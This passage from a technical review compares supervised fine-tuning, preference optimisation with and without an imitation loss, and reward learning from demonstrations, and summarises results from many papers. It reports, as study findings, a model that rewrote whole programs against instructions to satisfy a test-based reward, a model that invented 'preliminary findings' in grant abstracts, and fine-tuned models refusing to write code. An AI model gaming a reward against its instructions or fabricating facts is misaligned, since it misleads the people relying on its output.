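The DITTO result conflicts less with the 2025 budget experiment than it seems to, because five hundred examples is within the range where Raghavendra and colleagues also found demonstrations more useful. DITTO also depended on a model that could already follow instructions. When the researchers applied SFT to the base version of Mistral instead, the resulting model won only about 10% of its contests against DITTO. They suspect that a few demonstrations can't teach both a personal style and instruction-following.

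DITTO assumes that the person's text is better than anything the model writes. For a personal style this is nearly true by definition, since the person's writing is the standard. If the aim were a correct proof or a clear explanation, DITTO would, like AIHF, penalise the model's answers even when they were better than the person's. DITTO can also narrow a model's abilities. Some of the trained models refused to write computer programs, although switching off the added weights for such requests restored the ability.

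### Learning to recognise better answers

The value of comparisons also depends on whether answers differ by degree or are simply right or wrong. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) compared imitation with preference modelling in language models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Both methods used the same pairs of good and bad texts. The imitating model trained only on the good texts, while the preference model, an ordinary reward model, trained on the pairs. The researchers then measured how accurately each model picked the better text in pairs it hadn't trained on. The imitating model was counted as picking the text to which it gave the higher average log-probability per token.

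Preference modelling did much better than imitation on three tasks where quality comes in degrees, including choosing between two summaries, and its lead often grew with model size. The two methods performed about equally on six tasks with only two possible labels, including judging whether computer code passed its tests.

Summaries vary in quality by degree, so the better summary in one pair may be worse than the rejected summary in another. Askell and colleagues point out that imitation must either copy many mediocre texts or use only the best and discard the rest. A preference model can learn from every pair because it only needs to know which text is better. When the chosen examples are code that passes its tests, all of them are worth imitating, so imitation loses much less.

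Their results for code may understate the value of comparisons, because the models had already seen a lot of similar code, which made imitation unusually effective. The experiment also measured how well models recognise good text, not how well they write it. In 2025, Raghavendra and colleagues did test how well models write, and similarly found that comparisons added only modestly to SFT in maths, where the final answer is right or wrong.

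### When comparisons carry information

Much of the disagreement between these experiments comes down to how often the learner already produces the wanted behaviour. Suppose a share $p$ of its samples shows that behaviour, and a judge compares two independent samples. The comparison can favour the behaviour directly only if exactly one of the two shows it, which happens with probability

$$2p(1-p)$$

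| Share of samples with the behaviour | Useful pairs among 500 |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1 |
| 1% | 10 |
| 10% | 90 |
| 50% | 250 |

A single demonstration is guaranteed to show the behaviour, so at the top of the table it may be worth hundreds of comparisons. An agent that never scores in Montezuma's Revenge is roughly in this position, as is a model asked to imitate a stranger's emails. Once the behaviour appears in a tenth of the samples, comparisons provide plenty of contrasts between samples with and without it, and they can also separate good versions from poor ones.

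The calculation treats every pair as equal, but with real judges and tasks they aren't. Even when no clip shows full success, a judge who prefers clips closer to the goal can guide an agent towards it, though this wasn't enough in Cliff Walking. In the maths experiment, the format was present in the recorded pairs but rare in the base model's own output. For methods such as DPO, both the contrast within the pairs and the starting model matter.

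If a model already writes better answers than its demonstrators, the best behaviour appears in some of the model's own samples and is missing from the demonstrations, as it was in Enduro. None of the language-model experiments tested human examples worse than the model's own answers, so the advice drawn from them to begin with SFT applies to models that can still learn from the examples.

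## Experiments that add an imitation loss to preference training

In the budget experiments, imitation training stopped before DPO began. Other researchers have kept an imitation loss during preference training and compared the results with those of a run without it. Their findings conflict. On the same test of school mathematics, adding the loss raised one model's score by 11 percentage points and lowered another's by two.

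### A large gain on school mathematics

In 2024, Pang and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B Chat on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The model wrote 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems, and the researchers paired correct solutions with incorrect ones to make between 55,000 and 60,000 pairs. The imitation term, which trained the model to reproduce the correct solutions, had a weight of 1, chosen from four values between 0.25 and 2. They ran similar experiments on ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions) and MATH (competition problems). The table shows accuracy in per cent after one round of training.

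| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT on the chosen responses, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with an imitation term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

The imitation loss was essential for mathematics but only mildly helpful for science questions. On GSM8K, combining it with DPO worked much better than using either alone. On MATH, DPO alone brought no improvement, and the combination scored less than a point higher than imitation alone. On ARC-Challenge, DPO alone came within two points of the best result.

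Running SFT first and then DPO without the imitation term did not work as well as keeping the term during DPO, as the fourth row shows. On GSM8K, DPO with the imitation term again reached 73.1% accuracy when it started from the same SFT model.

Likelihood displacement explains part of this. On GSM8K, the log-probability of the chosen solutions fell during plain DPO, especially after SFT, but rose when the imitation loss was added. The problem with SFT alone was that it made the rejected solutions almost as probable as the chosen ones it was trained to imitate. On MATH, however, plain DPO made the chosen solutions slightly more probable but still didn't improve accuracy, so displacement can't fully explain why DPO failed there.

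Three more rounds, each using new solutions from the latest model, raised GSM8K accuracy to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6%. All of these rounds included the imitation term, so they don't show whether the term was still necessary after the first round.

### A loss for a model that already knew the task

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, got the opposite result from a similar design. They trained Gemma 1.1 7B to solve problems by writing Python code, reading the output and continuing, for up to six turns. They first trained it for three passes on 510,000 solutions written by Mixtral 8x7B, a larger model. They then ran three rounds of a version of DPO that ignores the text the Python interpreter returns. In each round the model wrote new solutions, and its correct ones became the chosen responses.

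The researchers also repeated the test on a model trained with only 100 steps of SFT, enough for it to learn to use Python for these problems.

| SFT | Preference training | GSM8K | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three passes | None | 77.5 | 46.1 |
| Three passes | DPO | 83.9 | 51.2 |
| Three passes | DPO with an imitation term | 81.7 | 49.5 |
| 100 steps | None | 50.8 | 23.7 |
| 100 steps | One round of DPO | 57.8 | 27.9 |
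| 100 steps | One round of DPO with an imitation term | 61.0 | 30.1 |

After full SFT, the run with the imitation loss peaked in the second round, while the run without it improved in all three. The imitation loss made the chosen responses more probable, as intended, but the model trained without it solved more problems. Partway through the third round, the chosen responses had a log-probability of about −126 with the loss and −166 without it, and the rejected responses had −222 with it and −350 without it.

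Xiong and colleagues suspect that the imitation term narrowed the range of solutions the model wrote. Later rounds depend on that range because every pair needs both a correct and an incorrect solution, and the share of correct samples had already risen from 47% to 76%. A separate test without the term supports this explanation. The researchers normally drew a third of their samples from the previous round's model. When they drew every sample from the newest model instead, accuracy fell by 0.8 points on GSM8K and by 1.7 on MATH, the same drop on MATH as with the imitation term.

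The lower half of the table suggests that the term helps when SFT has left the model underfitted, and Xiong and colleagues use this explanation to reconcile their results with those of Pang and colleagues. But the underfitted model trained for only one round, so a term that speeds up the first round and narrows the later ones would produce the same pattern, whatever the quality of the SFT.

The intensity of the DPO training may matter too. Xiong and colleagues found that their model's reasoning collapsed after a few steps at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, so they used $4\times10^{-7}$. Their best models typically appeared within 600 steps of 32 pairs each. Pang and colleagues used $7\times10^{-7}$ and allowed up to 5,000 steps of 16 pairs. The learning rates are hard to compare directly because the models differ so much in size, but the longer run gave plain DPO more opportunity to do damage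 that an imitation term could prevent.

### Better mathematics, worse chat

In another 2024 ablation, from *SimPO*, the same term both helped and hurt a single model. SimPO is a variant of DPO without a reference model. It compares two responses by their average log-probability per token and requires the chosen one to lead by a set margin. For the ablation, Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote several answers to each prompt, and a reward model ranked them to form pairs.

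The researchers measured chat quality with AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 model compares each answer with one of its own. The win rates below correct for the judge's tendency to favour long answers. The last two columns give accuracy on GSM8K with five worked examples in the prompt and with none. A dash marks a combination without a published result.

| Training | Chat win rate | GSM8K, five examples | GSM8K, no examples |
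| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26.0 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| SimPO | 53.7 | 55.7 | 57.4 |
| SimPO with an imitation term | 41.4 | 64.1 | – |
| SimPO at half the learning rate | 44.6 | – | 77.0 |

The imitation term restored about two thirds of the lost mathematics performance but removed nearly half of the gain in chat. Halving the learning rate seems to work better, since it restored more than nine tenths of the mathematics performance and kept a higher win rate. The comparison is rough, because the two mathematics tests differ and there is only one result for the imitation term, but it suggests that some of the term's benefit comes from keeping the model closer to where it started.

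Other methods in the same experiment show this trade-off. The four that include an imitation term averaged 65% on GSM8K and a 36% chat win rate. The five without one, including DPO and SimPO, averaged 57% on GSM8K and a 46% win rate. But one of those five, KTO, scored 66% on GSM8K and won only 34% of its chat comparisons, much like the methods with an imitation term. A method can preserve math accuracy by changing the model less, whether or not it includes an imitation term.

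Adding an imitation term to preference training doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its math accuracy. One of the four methods that include the term cut a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's accuracy on GSM8K from 28% to 5%. Some models keep their accuracy without it. Gemma 2 9B lost none on GSM8K after SimPO training at any of three learning rates.

Mathematics is more vulnerable than chat, according to an explanation cited in *SimPO*, because changing a single token can make a correct solution incorrect. The two responses in a mathematical pair may therefore share almost all their text, which may lead to likelihood displacement. However, Cho and colleagues found the reverse trade-off, in which the NLL loss improved instruction following but slightly hurt arithmetic, so the type of task alone doesn't predict whether adding the loss will help.

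### A small gain from a small weight

In the experiments above, the model being trained had written the responses. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, tested the imitation loss on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from various other models. They first ran SFT on Llama 3 8B with a separate set of conversations, then trained it with DPO plus an NLL loss on the chosen responses, with weights of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

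A weight of 0.03 worked best. It raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 24.3% to 26.1% but left the raw win rate at 21.9%. The 1.8-point gain is uncertain because Yuan and colleagues picked the best of five weights using the same benchmark on which they report results, and *SimPO* gives a standard deviation of about 1.1 points for the win rate of a similar model.

The figure of 0.03 is also hard to compare with weights from other experiments, because an NLL loss can sum over the tokens of an answer or average over them. Yuan and colleagues write theirs as a sum, but they report that, with a weight of 0.5, the weighted loss was about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training. The DPO loss starts at 0.69, so the unweighted NLL loss must have been about 1.4. This is plausible as an average per token but far too small for a whole answer, so they probably averaged.

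If so, for an answer of 300 tokens and $\beta=0.01$ (their setting in a closely matched run), a weight of 0.03 makes the imitation part of the gradient a fiftieth as strong as the preference part when training begins. Pang and colleagues also averaged over tokens, and their weight of 1 makes the imitation part initially a tenth as strong for a solution of 200 tokens and $\beta=0.1$. Cho and colleagues calculated that a weight of 1 makes the imitation part 20 times as strong, but this holds only if the loss is summed over tokens. Weights as different as 0.03 and 1 can therefore have fairly similar effects, and the effect of a weight of 1 depends heavily on whether the loss is summed or averaged.

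Yuan and colleagues got more from changing how DPO uses its reference model. DPO gives a pair less weight in training once the trained model favours the chosen response more than the reference does, even if both still rank the rejected response higher. Suppose the reference gives the chosen response a log-probability 3 lower than the rejected one, and training has reduced that gap to 1. At $\beta=1$, the pair's weight has already dropped to 12% of its maximum, although the model still ranks the pair wrongly. Their method, HyPO, treats the reference as neutral on such pairs, which keeps the weight at 73%.

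In the same comparison, HyPO raised the length-controlled win rate to 28.8% and the raw win rate to 28.5%. Even a stronger reference model, which had itself gone through preference training, ranked about 45% of the dataset's pairs wrongly, favouring the rejected response. An imitation term also keeps updating the model on these pairs, but it gives equal weight to pairs the model already ranks correctly.

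### Copying to correct a habit

Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, tested an added SFT loss when training a Qwen3-VL model to answer questions about images. The model wrote 32 responses to each prompt, a judge model scored them against a checklist made for that prompt, and the best and worst formed the preference pairs. Adding an SFT loss on the chosen responses made results worse in most kinds of task, and the final recipe sets the weight of that loss to zero.

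Counting was an exception. The original model tended to state a total before counting the objects one by one, which made it less accurate. Training it to copy the chosen responses helped replace this habit. Yu and colleagues believe the imitation loss leads to overfitting on easy examples.

They also tried pairs that other researchers had collected for a different family of models. DPO alone converged slowly on these. Adding the imitation term made the loss fall unevenly, perhaps because the model first had to adapt to an unfamiliar format. SFT on the chosen responses followed by DPO was the most stable and ended with the lowest loss. These results measure how well each method fitted the pairs, not how good its answers were.

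In *PhysMoDPO*, Zhang, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026) add an SFT loss to preference training for a model that generates movements of a simulated human body. The model proposes several movements for each description, and a controller carries them out in a physics simulator. A movement wins a pair only if it beats the other on every measure, such as stable footing and agreement with the description. The researchers apply the SFT loss to the winners because they expect preference training alone to reduce the quality of the movements.

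They compared this combination with copying the winners alone. For a generator that must move particular joints along a given path, copying alone cut the average error from 0.200 to 0.154, and the combination cut it to 0.130. For a stronger generator that works from text alone, copying made the movements slightly jerkier, while the combination made them smoother. Because the copying-only runs drop the comparisons and keep the imitation term, these results show what preference training adds to copying.

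### When copying still has something to teach

Neither the type of problem nor the source of the response pairs explains why these results differ. Pang and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues both used mathematics problems with checkable answers and pairs of the model's own responses, but their results disagree. *SimPO* and Yu and colleagues also used the model's own responses, and each found improvements on some tasks and declines on others.

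A better predictor may be whether copying the chosen responses would help by itself. Both mathematics experiments included a run that only copied the chosen responses, so its gain can be compared with the effect of adding the imitation term to DPO.

| Model and test | Gain from copying alone | Effect of adding the term to DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, GSM8K | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, MATH | +4.3 | +5.3 |
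| Llama 2 70B Chat, ARC-Challenge | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B after full SFT, GSM8K | +1.7 | −2.2 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B after full SFT, MATH | +1.2 | −1.7 |

The imitation term helped a lot where imitation alone taught the model a lot, and did harm where imitation taught it little. Five results from two experiments are thin evidence, and the Gemma runs went on for more rounds. But the pattern is consistent with the gains after 100 steps of SFT and with the exception for counting, and a developer can check it with little compute by running SFT on the chosen responses before setting the term's weight.

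The idea that the term helps only underfitted models is also consistent with Pang and colleagues' finding that it was just as useful after a round of SFT. That round had brought their model to just 65% on GSM8K, and further training with the term eventually took it above 81%, so the model still had a lot to learn about the task after SFT.

### Updating the reference model

Xiong and colleagues also varied DPO's reference model, which limits how far the trained model drifts. In their main runs, each round of DPO used the latest model as its reference. Keeping the SFT model as the reference throughout lowered final accuracy from 83.9% to 79.9% on GSM8K and from 51.2% to 48.0% on MATH.

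The fixed reference may have reversed some of the model's progress as well as slowing it. Both versions use the SFT model as the reference in the first round, after which the main run scored 81.5% and 49.1%. If the fixed-reference run matched those scores, it then got worse over the next two rounds. By then the model in training was better at mathematics than its reference, so the setup is fairly similar to a developer keeping a model anchored to examples that are worse than what it can now produce.

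The choice of reference mattered more than the strength of the penalty, $\beta$. With an updated reference, GSM8K accuracy stayed between 81.7% and 83.9% as $\beta$ ranged from 0.01 to 0.5. The smallest value produced the best model after one round, but that model's samples soon became too similar to make useful pairs. A value of 0.1 did best overall.

Yu and colleagues' model likewise scored 61.0 on their own benchmark when they split the comparisons into three parts and updated the reference model between them, compared with 59.3 when they trained in a single stage. Xiong and colleagues caution that a fixed reference should protect a model's other abilities better than an updated one. They tested only mathematics, where checking the final answer gives a more reliable reward than a learned score does for chat, so moving far from the reference was less risky than usual.

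### Whose text the term copies

Humans wrote almost none of the text that these models were trained to imitate. Xiong and colleagues, *SimPO*, Yu and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues used the model's own best outputs as targets, while Yuan and colleagues used the better of two responses from other models.

Pang and colleagues included a human-written solution for each GSM8K problem, but at the model's starting accuracy, a typical problem would also have had about 17 correct samples. The human solution would have been a large share of the correct solutions only for problems the model rarely or never solved. ARC-Challenge supplies no human reasoning, and the imitation loss helped there too. Imitating the human solutions alone brought GSM8K accuracy to 63.5%, slightly below the 65.2% from imitating the model's own correct solutions, which were more numerous.

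These experiments therefore test whether it helps to keep a model close to good outputs in general, and they provide little evidence about human demonstrations. A judge has already preferred each chosen response to another output, usually one from the same model, so imitating it may narrow what the model writes but shouldn't lower the quality much. Human demonstrations haven't been screened this way. Since imitating even chosen responses can lower a model's score by two points in mathematics or twelve in chat, imitating worse examples could do more harm, as incomplete revisions did in Misra and colleagues' email experiment.

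A developer can also use measured performance to choose whether a model copies an expert or its own attempt. *PGPO* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains agents to do simulated household chores, shop online and craft items in a game. The agent attempts tasks for which the researchers already have an expert's sequence of actions. Whichever sequence earns the higher reward, the agent's or the expert's, becomes the chosen response in DPO, and an imitation term with a weight of 1 trains the agent to copy it.

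On the shopping task, which awards partial scores, an agent that outdoes the expert would therefore start to copy itself. The other two tasks are scored only as success or failure, so an agent can at best tie with an expert who succeeds, and a tie produces no comparison. With Llama 2 7B, the method averaged 67.1 across the tasks, against 53.9 for SFT. The method also adds a second set of comparisons and a new format for plans, so that gap doesn't show how much the imitation term contributed.

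## Experiments that learn a reward from demonstrations

A developer can use demonstrations to train a critic model instead of training the main model to copy them. The critic scores an answer by how likely it is to have come from the expert. The main model then writes its own answers and learns from the critic's scores by reinforcement learning. This is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) applied to text. It is most attractive for tasks such as essay writing, where good examples are plentiful but no program can check an answer.

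### The adversarial loop

Most of these methods train the critic and the model together, in rounds:

1. The model writes answers to a batch of questions, often after some reasoning that the critic doesn't see.
2. The critic reads the model's answers and the expert's, and estimates the probability that each one is the expert's.
3. An update makes the critic's estimates more accurate.
4. A reinforcement learning update makes the model more likely to write the kind of answer that the critic took for the expert's.

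Ho and Ermon introduced this scheme in 2016 for simulated control tasks. The critic has to keep learning because a model trained against a fixed critic can learn to score well without answering like the expert. If the expert's answers are longer than the model's, the critic will at first reward length. The model then writes longer answers until the critic can't tell the two apart by length and has to learn another difference.

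Let $\rho(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the expert writes answer $y$. If the critic sees equal numbers of answers from the expert and the model, its best possible estimate is

$$D^*(x,y)=\frac{\rho(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)+\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

This is one half for every answer once the model writes exactly as the expert does. The loop therefore trains the model to copy the expert, as SFT does. But because the model is trained on text it generates, it can learn to recover from its own mistakes. It can also develop reasoning that the demonstrations leave out.

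### Early work with language models

Shi and colleagues applied IRL to text generation in 2018, with much smaller models than today's. Several methods for large language models appeared in 2024, some of which didn't use a separate critic. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN. Like DITTO, it trains the model to prefer each demonstration to the model's own answer, then repeats this with new answers. SPIN did about as well after its first round as DPO trained on 62,000 new examples, and better on most benchmarks after its second.

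In *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024), Li, Zeng and colleagues derived SPIN as a special case of IRL and tried regenerating the model's answers more often. The average score of a seven-billion-parameter model on six benchmarks rose from 59.48 to 61.03, but SPIN's second round had already reached 61.02. In a more informative experiment, they trained models on only the preferred responses from a public preference dataset, then compared the probabilities the models gave to preferred and rejected responses in the test set. Models trained with the IRL methods gave higher probability to the preferred responses, while those trained with SFT gave higher probability to the rejected ones. Contrasting demonstrations with a model's own text can therefore teach it something about quality that it doesn't learn by copying the demonstrations.

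Sun and van der Schaar (2024) pointed out in *InverseRLignment* that a critic trained to tell demonstrations from the model's own answers may learn little about which answers are better. The demonstrations usually come from people or a stronger model, so they differ from the model's answers in vocabulary and format as well as quality, and the critic can tell them apart by vocabulary and format alone.

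### The reward inside an SFT model

SFT itself can be read as a way of learning a reward, as Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove. Let $s_t$ be the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and $a_t$ the next token. A language model gives each possible token a score $Q(s_t,a_t)$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)=Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t),\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$$

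Now treat each score as an immediate reward plus the value of the position the token leads to, so that $Q(s_t,a_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_{t+1})$. When we add up the log-probabilities over a whole answer, the intermediate values cancel. With the value of a finished answer set to zero, this leaves

$$\log\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)-V(s_0)$$

$V(s_0)$ expands to the logarithm of a sum, over every complete answer, of the exponential of that answer's total reward. The right-hand side is therefore the log-likelihood under the noisily optimal demonstrator model from maximum-entropy IRL, with $\lambda=1$. SFT fits a reward under which the expert chose this answer over everything else the model could write, including answers the expert couldn't have written.

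The equivalence also gives a reward for every token. The log-probability under the SFT model would serve, but it is never positive, so a model could score well by writing very little. *Beyond Imitation* subtracts the log-probability under a checkpoint saved halfway through SFT:

$$\hat r(s_t,a_t)=\log\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{half}}(a_t\mid s_t)$$

A token gets a positive reward if the second half of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) made it more probable. In one example problem, a worker earns 1.2 times the normal rate for overtime. When the researchers changed a correct solution to multiply by 2.2 instead of 1.2, the reward fell at the wrong digit and changed little for most other tokens.

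They ran SFT on four pretrained models with 100,000 demonstrations written by language models, then trained them further on the same prompts with reinforcement learning, using this reward. With GPT-4o as the judge, the resulting models beat their SFT versions in 55% to 67% of comparisons on three sets of instructions. Models trained with SPIN did so in 51% to 59%. Without the halfway checkpoint, the win rate fell to between 40% and 51%.

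This reward favors further change in whatever direction SFT was moving the model. If SFT on poor demonstrations had been making the model worse, the reward would favor further decline. The researchers used models without instruction tuning so that the demonstrations would still be informative.

### Learning to reason from answers alone

Two other papers use a critic that keeps learning, and both compare it with an exact checker. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduces RARO, in which one language model both answers questions and acts as the critic. As the critic, it reads the expert's answer and its own answer to the same question, reasons about them, and picks one or declares a tie. The critic role receives a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer, and the answering role receives 1 if the critic picks the model's answer. Both receive a partial reward for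 a tie.

In one setting, the critic earned 0.55 for declaring a tie, so picking an answer was worthwhile only if it was more than 55% sure. Without the tie option, a critic that could no longer tell the answers apart would have to guess, which would add noise to the model's reward. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on mathematics fell from 41.3% to 38.6% without the tie option, to 36.9% when the critic saw one answer at a time, and to 35.4% when the critic was trained on recent answers without a stored history of older ones.

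In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) use a simpler critic in a method they call Reinforced Adversarial Learning. The critic is a separate language model that reads one answer, without its reasoning, and estimates the probability that the answer came from the reference set. Apart from a formatting rule, that probability is the whole reward for the model being trained. Because the critic is separate, they could make it much larger than that model. They also skip updates to the critic when it becomes too accurate, so that the model being trained can still get some reward.

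The table gives results for the largest model in each task from Cai and colleagues and the best critic in each task from Bou and colleagues. Figures are percentages of correct answers, except for poetry, where they show how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the expert's.

| Study | Task | SFT | Critic's reward | Exact checker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cai and colleagues | Combine four numbers to make 24 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
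| Cai and colleagues | General mathematics | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Cai and colleagues | Poetry | 5.9 | 25.0 | – |
| Bou and colleagues | Multiply two four-digit numbers | 0.5 | 94.9 | 93.8 |
| Bou and colleagues | Reach a target number, in code | 44.9 | 87.8 | 85.8 |
| Bou and colleagues | Turn a molecule's structure into its formula | 94.5 | 81.6 | 67.9 |

The critic's reward beat SFT by 14 to 94 points on the four arithmetic and mathematics tasks. Much of this advantage comes from reasoning, because a model trained by reinforcement learning can work out an answer before giving it. The multiplication demonstrations contain only the product, so SFT trains the model to state it without any working. SFT was 13 points better on chemical formulas, where Bou and colleagues suggest that explicit reasoning may matter less.

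Adding reasoning to the demonstrations helped SFT only partly. Cai and colleagues had the starting model write an explanation for each expert answer, then trained it on both. It reached 48.6% on general mathematics, nine points below the model trained with the critic's reward. Three rounds of DPO that always favoured the expert's answer over the model's, much as SPIN does, reached only 36.9%, below the 44.2% the model had scored before any training.

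A learned critic can do better than an exact checker, perhaps because its scores are graded. When every attempt at a question fails, a checker gives them all zero and the model learns nothing from that question, but the critic tended to give higher scores to wrong answers closer to the truth. The comparison isn't quite even, because Bou and colleagues trained with the critic for longer than with the checker. The critic also had to be large. On the coding task, a critic with 1.7 billion parameters reached 71.8%, against 87.8% for one with 32 billion.

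Retraining the critic mattered most for open-ended writing. In one test, all the reference texts were abstracts of biomedical papers, but the prompt didn't mention the field. With a critic trained alongside the model, nearly all of the model's abstracts became biomedical, and they stayed varied. With a fixed commercial model as the judge, 125 of 128 abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters, even though the judge had received an explicit description of the field.

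### When the expert is no longer better

These critics learn to tell the expert's answers from the model's. While the expert's answers are better, quality helps identify them, so the critic learns to reward quality. Once the model's answers become better than the expert's, higher quality is evidence that the model wrote the answer.

Suppose an expert answers 80% of questions correctly, and the critic can see only whether an answer is correct. The formula for $D^*$ gives the following scores:

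| Model's accuracy | Score for a correct answer | Score for a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 62% | 29% |
| 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 47% | 67% |

If the expert is right 80% of the time, a model that starts at 50% accuracy improves because correct answers score higher. The incentive disappears when the model reaches 80%, and a model at 90% would score higher by making mistakes. Using pairs of answers doesn't solve this. Cai and colleagues describe their critic as picking the better answer, but they reward it for picking the expert's. If the model is at 90% and its errors are independent of the expert's, then when exactly one answer in a pair is wrong, it is the expert's 69% of the time, so the critic would learn to pick the wrong answer.

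Real critics can also use style, and might identify the expert's answer from a few habits even when the model's answer is better. An answer unlike anything the expert writes would then receive almost no reward, however good it was.

None of these experiments shows the reversal, because the demonstrations were nearly always better than the model's answers. The mathematical references were correct, so no model could be more accurate. GPT-5 still preferred the expert's poem to the best model's about three quarters of the time. The gains over SFT therefore come from conditions that favour this kind of critic.

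However, Bou and colleagues' coding task shows milder signs of the problem. Late in training, when most of the model's answers were correct, the critic could still tell many of them from the reference solutions. The researchers suggest that this may be because a puzzle can have several solutions, and the model's differ from the references. If so, the critic was lowering the reward for some correct answers because they didn't resemble the references.

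In the hardest test, a model wrote abstracts for US National Institutes of Health grant proposals from their titles alone. People who had or were working towards a biomedical doctorate tried to tell each generated abstract from a real one shown beside it. They chose wrongly 55% of the time after the model's critic training, compared with 44% before it and 21% to 37% for three leading commercial models.

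This test measures resemblance, so it can't show whether the commercial models' abstracts were worse or just recognisable. Resemblance also isn't always desirable. The trained model's later abstracts cite preliminary findings, as real proposals do, but the model was given only a title, so it must have made the findings up.

### Changing what the critic learns from

Changing which texts count as good can keep the critic from relying on style. Sun and van der Schaar used answers from the SFT model as the good examples and answers from the model before SFT as the bad ones. Both sets come from versions of the same model, so their style is mostly the same, and they differ mainly in what the model learned from the demonstrations.

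They tested this in 2024 on two small models, GPT-2 for harmlessness and Gemma 2B for helpfulness, using demonstrations from GPT-4. The SFT model wrote several answers to each prompt, and the critic picked one. Critics trained with these labels picked better answers than critics trained on the demonstrations themselves. GPT-4 judged the picked answers better than the SFT model's ordinary answers 93% of the time on helpfulness and 68% on harmlessness. The picked answers did about as well as those picked by a reward model trained on human comparisons, winning more often on harmlessness and less often on helpfulness.

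The harmlessness test comes closest to testing a model that has surpassed its demonstrator. The SFT model already scored higher than GPT-4's demonstrations on an independent reward model, and using the critic to choose among its samples still gave better answers. But the comparison with GPT-4 is uneven because GPT-4 refused some of the test prompts. Like the halfway-checkpoint reward, the method also depends on SFT having improved the model. If SFT makes the model worse, the labels mark the worse answers as good.

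Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace authorship with agreement on the final answer. Their critic learns from two groups of reasoning:

| Good examples | Bad examples |
| --- | --- |
| The expert's reasoning | The model's reasoning when it reaches a different final answer |
| The model's reasoning when it reaches the expert's final answer | The expert's reasoning with errors added, such as a changed number |

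Since both groups contain text by the model and by the expert, authorship is a much weaker clue. A three-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 31% with labels based on authorship to 56% with labels based on agreement. With the same change, the correlation between the critic's reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47, and adding the altered expert reasoning raised it to 0.54.

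Across three larger models and three datasets, the method beat SFT in seven of nine cases, counting the best of three ways of spacing rewards along the text. It gained 14 to 16 points on GSM8K. On broad science and medical questions, results ranged from about four points worse than SFT to about two and a half points better. More frequent rewards could destabilise training. One model scored 38.4% on GSM8K when every token was rewarded, compared with 85.8% when it received a single reward at the end.

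GSM8K is the only one of the three datasets with human-written solutions. Learning to copy them may have harmed models that already reasoned in more detail, which would make the gain over SFT larger than the gain over the starting model. Even then, the result would be encouraging for developers with mediocre demonstrations, because agreement labels let a model depart from the expert's reasoning as long as it reaches the same answer.

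Agreement with the expert indicates correctness only when the expert is right. If the expert gets one question in ten wrong, a model that answers those questions correctly is marked wrong on each. In these datasets, comparing final answers is almost as informative as using an exact checker, even though Fanconi and colleagues describe the method as verifier-free. Essays and poems usually have no final answer to compare.

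### Adding a separate test of quality

A developer can also use the critic only to score resemblance and measure quality separately. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the critic's score by the result of a separate test, so an answer that fails the test gets no reward. Among answers that pass, the critic gives higher scores to those that look more like human work.

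They tested this on repairing faulty programs, with human repairs as the demonstrations. When trained with the critic alone, the model kept its changes small, as people do, but its repairs didn't become more accurate. Rewarding only programs that passed their tests raised accuracy, but the model learned to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions not to. Training with the product of the two rewards raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping the changes about as small as human ones.

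Differences between the tasks may explain why the critic failed to teach accuracy here, when Bou and colleagues' critics taught arithmetic without a checker. A product or a short formula leaves little room for style, so a critic can hardly tell the answers apart without learning something about correctness. In a program repair, the size of the change is easy to see and may be enough to identify the author. Bou and colleagues also used critics much larger than the models they trained.

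For stories, the separate test was a language model, the training judge, that compared each story with a human one for the same prompt. A different judge scored the results. The starting model won 2% of comparisons with human stories. Training with the critic alone barely changed this, and SFT lowered it. Multiplying the critic's score by the training judge's verdict raised the win rate to 22%. Using the training judge's reward alone raised it slightly more, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with a tenth of the human ones. Keeping the critic in the reward may therefore be worthwhile despite the slightly lower win rate.

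When the critic read whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the model's stories varied widely during training. Damani and colleagues got steadier results by giving the critic short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone.

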